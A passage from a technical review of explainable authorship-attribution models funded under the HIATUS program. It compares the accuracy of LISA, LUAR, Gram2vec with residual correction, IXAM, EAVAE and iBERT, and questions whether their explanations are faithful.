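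LISA's errors on topical decoys count against that explanation, because they suggest that it does not suppress topic very well. Patel and colleagues point out in the LISA paper that LISA can detect that two texts are both about video games, but not which game they discuss. This distinction may resolve the conflict. The broad topic is enough to make LISA pick the wrong sentence out of two, but it is little help in picking one reviewer out of 500, where the name of a particular game could be decisive. LISA may therefore lose the topical details that help retrieval and keep the broad themes that cause mistakes. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

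Lost topical detail can't explain LISA's low score on the hard PAN sets, however, because topic doesn't help any model there. LISA scores 48 on them, while LUAR-CRUD scores 61 and CISR 66. If ignoring topic were LISA's main handicap, its gap with LUAR should narrow when topic stops helping, but it widens from two points to 13. LISA must therefore be missing information about style itself. A fixed list of 768 statements may be too coarse to capture an individual's habits. If so, LISA loses accuracy because it was made readable, or at least because it was made readable in this way.

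Poor training could have the same effect. LUAR was trained to tell authors apart, while LISA learned its 768 scores from GPT-3's error-prone labels for a much smaller set of posts. Only LISA's optional weighting layers were trained on texts with known authors, and it is unclear whether STEB included one. Rivera Soto and colleagues describe the LISA they tested as "a linear projection over an EncT5 encoder", which fits both the plain and the weighted versions. If they used plain LISA, some of the gap reflects a missing training step. That step can't explain the whole gap, because RoBERTa-base and the n-grams had no authorship training either, and both beat LISA at retrieval.

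A person can check every n-gram against the text, and n-grams still score 50.95, so at least eight points of LISA's 35-point gap come from something other than readability. N-grams pick up topic as well as style, though, which probably helps their score.

Content independence does not always reduce accuracy. CISR and StyleDistance both beat LUAR-CRUD on the hard PAN sets and at retrieval in French, Italian, Polish and Spanish, where StyleDistance scores 44.45, CISR 37.93, LUAR-CRUD 30.07 and LISA 26.70. These are the conditions that mattered for HIATUS. Topic isn't useful in them, but LISA still gains no accuracy to offset what it loses where topic is useful.

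Measuring how much accuracy LISA gives up for readability would require training two models on the same texts and authors, with the same objective, and restricting only one to readable scores. Neither the LISA paper nor STEB includes such an experiment. The closest comparison is between the two weighting layers from 2023, which were trained on the same authorship data. The more readable layer, with one weight per attribute, scored 0.79 on STEL, and the matrix scored 0.73. Readability didn't lower the score in that final step, but both layers used the same 768 scores, so the comparison can't show what was already lost in reducing the texts to those scores.

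## Can an accurate authorship model also explain itself?

Other HIATUS researchers have tried to keep a neural model's accuracy and get the explanation separately. One group left LUAR unchanged and described its embeddings in words afterwards. Another started with predictions based on countable grammatical features and trained a neural network to correct the errors. The corrected system comes close to LUAR's accuracy, but neither group has shown that its explanations give the real reasons for a decision.

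### Putting LUAR's embeddings into words

Alshomary and colleagues assumed that LUAR places authors with similar habits in the same region of its embedding space. If so, a description of the region should also fit a new text that lands there. Their method has four steps:

1. Average the embeddings of each training author's documents, which gives one point per author.
2. Group nearby authors into clusters, and take the centre of each cluster as a reference point.
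3. Label each reference point with the style features that Llama 3 found unusually often in the cluster's documents.
4. For a new text, find the nearest reference points and report their features.

They applied this to LUAR and to a version of LUAR they had fine-tuned on the program's development data. They measured accuracy by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of different-author pairs wrongly accepted equals the share of same-author pairs wrongly rejected. It was 6% for LUAR and 2% for the fine-tuned version.

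To check the reference points, the researchers replaced each embedding with a list of its similarities to those points and compared texts using only these lists. They then measured how closely the results correlated with the model's own similarity scores, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect agreement. For comparison, they also tried random points, points for 18 styles from an older collection called xSLUE, and points for 57 features merged from LISA's training data. Each error rate below is the fine-tuned model's 2% plus the reported increase.

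| Reference points | Agreement with LUAR | Agreement with fine-tuned LUAR | Equal error rate, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author clusters | 0.79 | 0.79 | 6% |
| LISA features | 0.56 | 0.23 | 16% |
| xSLUE styles | 0.39 | 0.29 | 22% |
| Random points | 0.31 | 0.38 | 22% |

Each point in the LISA row is the average embedding of the Reddit posts that GPT-3 had labelled with a feature, so the row does not test LISA's 768 scores. With the fine-tuned model, these points agreed less well than random ones, though they still gave fewer errors. The low agreement may be due to the mismatch between the Reddit posts and the tutorials, news and forum answers used for fine-tuning. The author clusters had the advantage of coming from the same collection as the test documents.

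The 0.79 agreement supports the reference points but not their descriptions. The test doesn't use the descriptions, so shuffling them among the clusters wouldn't change the result. The evidence for the descriptions comes from the human ratings, in which the selected features averaged higher than the poorly fitting ones for 72% of the 40 documents. The reference points are also an approximation, since using them triples the fine-tuned model's error rate.

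### Did the explanations help people?

Alshomary and colleagues asked four hired annotators to pick which of three candidate documents was by the same author as a query document. Of the 40 tasks, 20 included explanations, which were short paragraphs ChatGPT had written from each document's top features.

On tasks the model got right, three of the four annotators did better with explanations, and the fourth stayed at 71%. Average accuracy rose from 57% to 77% (guessing would give 33%). Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.03 to 0.45.

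These figures come from very few answers. The individual accuracies (43%, 71% and 83%) match 3/7, 5/7 and 5/6, so one answer probably moved an annotator's score by about 15 points. The two conditions also used different documents, which may not have been equally hard.

The abstract presents the 20-point gain as a general improvement in human performance, but that figure excludes the tasks that the model got wrong, a fifth of the total. The annotators failed on those tasks both with and without explanations. IARPA wanted explanations that would let an analyst catch a spurious attribution, and these did not. The higher agreement may mean that the explanations led people towards the model's answer, whether or not it was right.

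Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test faithfulness. Kim and Jurgens object that, in both this method and LISA, a language model writes the descriptions from the text, so they may not reflect what the embedding contains. Llama 3 never receives LUAR's vectors, so it can report a writing habit that LUAR doesn't use and miss one that it does.

Kim and Jurgens instead built a decoder that receives only the style vector, not the text. Using 1.8 million of their machine-written texts, they trained a small network to translate each text's vector into input for a language model, which had to reproduce the original style instructions. An AI judge scored the decoder's descriptions 43% higher than those from models that could read the text. The decoder's descriptions are better evidence of what a vector contains, but they don't show which parts of two vectors made the vectors similar.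 The decoder also learned only from machine-written texts and a list of 1,010 preset features, so it may be unable to describe an individual's more unusual habits.

### An interactive version

*IXAM* (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed clusters with a map that the user can explore. The unidentified author, the candidates and a background set of Reddit authors appear as dots, with similar embeddings close together. When the user zooms in on a region, GPT-4o describes the style that up to ten of its authors share. A second program, Gram2vec, lists those authors' most frequent grammatical features. The user can then highlight any of these features in the texts. IXAM goes further than the highlighting that IARPA had ruled insufficient, because it names the feature that each highlight marks.

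Three graduate students tested IXAM on predictions by CISR, the model designed to ignore topic. Each judged whether the model had named the right author, first in five tasks with the older, fixed explanations and then in five with IXAM. In each set, the model was right three times and wrong twice. The students' average accuracy was 87% with both systems. One student did better with IXAM, one did worse and one did the same.

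Confidence changed more. When the model was wrong, the students' average confidence fell from 4.3 out of 5 with the fixed explanations to 3.2 with IXAM, and when it was right, their confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.9. A good explanation should have this effect, but each student saw only two wrong predictions per system. All three used IXAM second, after one of its developers demonstrated it, so practice may have helped. The map alone could also have lowered their confidence, since it shows how close the candidates are without describing style.

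Alshomary and colleagues concede that IXAM's explanations "might not be faithful" because the tool produces them after the model has made its prediction. They suggest editing the highlighted features and seeing whether the prediction changes, a check similar to IARPA's editing test.

### Starting from features that a reader can count

Peter Zeng and other researchers at Stony Brook University set a stricter standard in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification*. They want every feature's value to be traceable to reproducible evidence in the text. This excludes features that reasonable readers could disagree about, such as formality. They also exclude features that a language model generates, citing LISA as an example, because the model's output doesn't show how it got from the text to the feature.

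A reader can check whether a text contains an emoji but can't recompute a LISA score of 0.88. LISA's explanations can still be faithful to its calculation. In the version with one weight per attribute, a list of the largest terms in the distance would accurately reflect the calculation, even if some scores misdescribed the texts.

The Stony Brook system takes its features from Gram2vec. *Gram2Vec* (Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow, 2024) lists 680 of them in nine groups, including letters, punctuation marks, function words, pairs of adjacent parts of speech, and constructions such as the passive. Gram2vec divides each feature's count by the total for its group, then expresses the result as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for a background set of texts.

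In one example, a writer of text messages scores 6.72 for following a coordinating conjunction with a subordinating one. The score comes from two phrases, "but why" and "But with". Anyone can find them, so the feature is traceable, but two phrases are weak evidence of a habit. The count also depends on the parser labelling "with" as a subordinating conjunction, which many readers would dispute.

Gram2vec is much less accurate than LUAR. In a test by Zeng and colleagues, its equal error rate was 27.6%, compared with 15.5% for LUAR. A weighted combination of the two had a rate of 15.1%, only slightly better than LUAR alone.

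### Adding a neural correction

Residualized similarity combines the two differently, by training a neural network to predict Gram2vec's error. Let s be the cosine similarity of two texts' Gram2vec vectors, which runs from −1 to 1. Let y be the correct answer, 1 for the same author and −1 for different authors. The network learns to predict the residual

r = y − s

and the system adds its prediction, r̂, to the original similarity:

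final score = s + r̂

If the final score is above a chosen threshold, the system classifies the texts as having the same author. In the main version, the correction network starts from LUAR and also receives the Gram2vec vectors. The comparison below uses AUC, where random guessing scores 0.50. The LUAR column shows results for a version of LUAR fine-tuned on the same pairs of texts.

| Texts | Gram2vec | Gram2vec plus correction | LUAR |
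|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Pikabu comments (Russian) | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The correction recovers most of the accuracy that Gram2vec lacks. The Stony Brook researchers tried seven neural models and saw no clear pattern in whether the combined system or the neural model did better. But the combined system scored lower in 17 of the 22 comparisons, usually by one to four points. Such a small loss is acceptable if the explanations are sound.

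The network learns to remove Gram2vec's influence along with its mistakes. If it predicted the residual perfectly, the final score would be s + (y − s), which equals y. Gram2vec's similarity, s, would cancel out, and the grammatical features would have no effect on the system's answer.

In practice the cancellation is incomplete, but another of their experiments suggests that most of the system's accuracy comes from the correction. They replaced Gram2vec with ELFEN, a different set of readable features. On Reddit, ELFEN alone scored 0.59, not far above guessing, yet the corrected system again scored 0.80. The researchers count this as a success because the method works with more than one feature set. It also means that using weaker readable features made no difference to the final accuracy.

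The readable features help as input to the network. Without them, the corrected system's AUC on Reddit fell from 0.80 to 0.73. But the network mixes them with LUAR's embeddings, and nobody can trace their effect inside it.

### How much of the decision is readable?

The researchers measure how far each decision rests on Gram2vec with a figure they call interpretability confidence. For a same-author decision it is

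(1 + s) / (1 + s + |r̂|)

and for a different-author decision it is

(1 − s) / (1 − s + |r̂|)

Gram2vec's contribution to a decision is the distance between its similarity score and the end of the scale opposite that decision. In one example, two passages of fan fiction by different authors have a Gram2vec similarity of 0.09 and a correction of 0.29. The final score of 0.38 is below the threshold of 0.5, so the system correctly decides that the authors differ. The opposite end of the scale is 1, so Gram2vec contributes 0.91. Dividing this by the sum of the contribution and the correction, 1.20, gives an interpretability confidence of 0.76.

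A second pair, by a single author, has a similarity of 0.20. Gram2vec alone would wrongly decide that the authors differ. The network adds 0.82, which gives

0.20 + 0.82 = 1.02

and reverses the decision. The interpretability confidence is 1.20/2.02, or 0.59, which the researchers call "moderately high". More than half of the credit goes to a component that had reached the wrong answer.

This happens because the formula counts any similarity above −1 as a contribution from Gram2vec. Suppose the similarity is 0, so the features favor neither decision, and the correction is 0.6. The final score is 0.6, enough for a same-author decision that comes entirely from the network, but the interpretability confidence is still 1/1.6, or 0.63. With a similarity of −0.2 and a correction of 0.8, the features favor a different-author decision, yet the interpretability confidence is still 0.50.

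The average on the Reddit test was 0.65, barely more than the uninformative similarity gets in this example. The measure only compares the sizes of two numbers, so it doesn't show that the readable features supported the decision, or that the system would have decided differently without them. Counting how often Gram2vec alone produces the same decision would be more useful.

The system also lists the features that two texts share. For the reversed pair, these include frequent passives and a lack of commas. The excerpts do contain "was connected", "was passed down" and "was created", and neither has a comma. These similarities are real, but Gram2vec's score already accounted for them, and they were not enough. The correction of 0.82 determined the result, and the system does not explain that correction.

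An analyst could still use the traceable features as evidence, apart from the system's decision. That would suit a linguist better than a non-expert, who may not understand a feature like "pos_bigrams:PREP PUNCT". The researchers describe their method, which HIATUS partly funded, as a component rather than a complete explainable system. They leave the design of an interface for either kind of user to future work.

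### Making explanation part of training

*Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* describes EAVAE, a partly HIATUS-funded model from the University of Oregon and Adobe Research that learns to write explanations during training. The developers first trained a style encoder on 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors, then added a separate encoder for content. A language model has to reconstruct each document from its style and content vectors. It also receives the style vectors of two documents and has to state whether the same person wrote both and explain why.

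On the HIATUS development data, EAVAE's mean reciprocal rank was 47.3%, compared with 29.2% for LUAR. Much of that gain came from the first stage of training, which reached 41.2% without any explanations. When the developers replaced the explaining component with a plain classifier, the full system's score fell to 45.5%, so learning to explain seems to have improved accuracy slightly.

The evidence for the explanations is weaker. Another language model, QwQ-32B, wrote the example explanations that EAVAE learned from, and it was given the answer to whether each pair of texts had the same author. Its explanations therefore justified a given answer rather than recording how anyone had reached it. EAVAE ranks candidates using only the similarity of their style vectors, so the written explanation doesn't affect the result. The developers report no test of explanation quality and call for more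 research on how faithful and useful the explanations are.

In *iBERT*, Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2026) tried to make the embedding itself readable. Their model represents each word or word fragment as a mixture of eight components, called senses, and adds these up to represent a sentence. A user can remove one sense and measure what changes. The paper's acknowledgements name no funder, but Milad Alshomary's project page, *Explainability for Authorship Attribution Analysis*, lists both iBERT and IXAM as work within HIATUS.

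The model learned its senses in training, and Anand and colleagues then looked for the styles that activated each one. One sense responded to misspellings and missing capitals, and another to humour, sarcasm, metaphor and offensive language. When they removed the spelling sense, the distance between texts with and without those features shrank by 66%, while distances for unrelated styles changed by only about 4% on average. Other senses were less distinct. For example, removing the one associated with determiners and certainty reduced the relevant distances by only 7%.

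This test is more direct than the others because it changes the embedding and measures the effect. However, it covers separate features of style, not authorship decisions, and Anand and colleagues did not ask people to judge any explanations. An analyst could also learn little from eight broad senses, since a match on the second one described above could mean shared sarcasm or shared swearing. On the PAN verification sets, iBERT's AUC was between 0.58 and 0.62. An ordinary BERT model with the same training did about as well on short inputs and better than every version of iBERT on longer ones.
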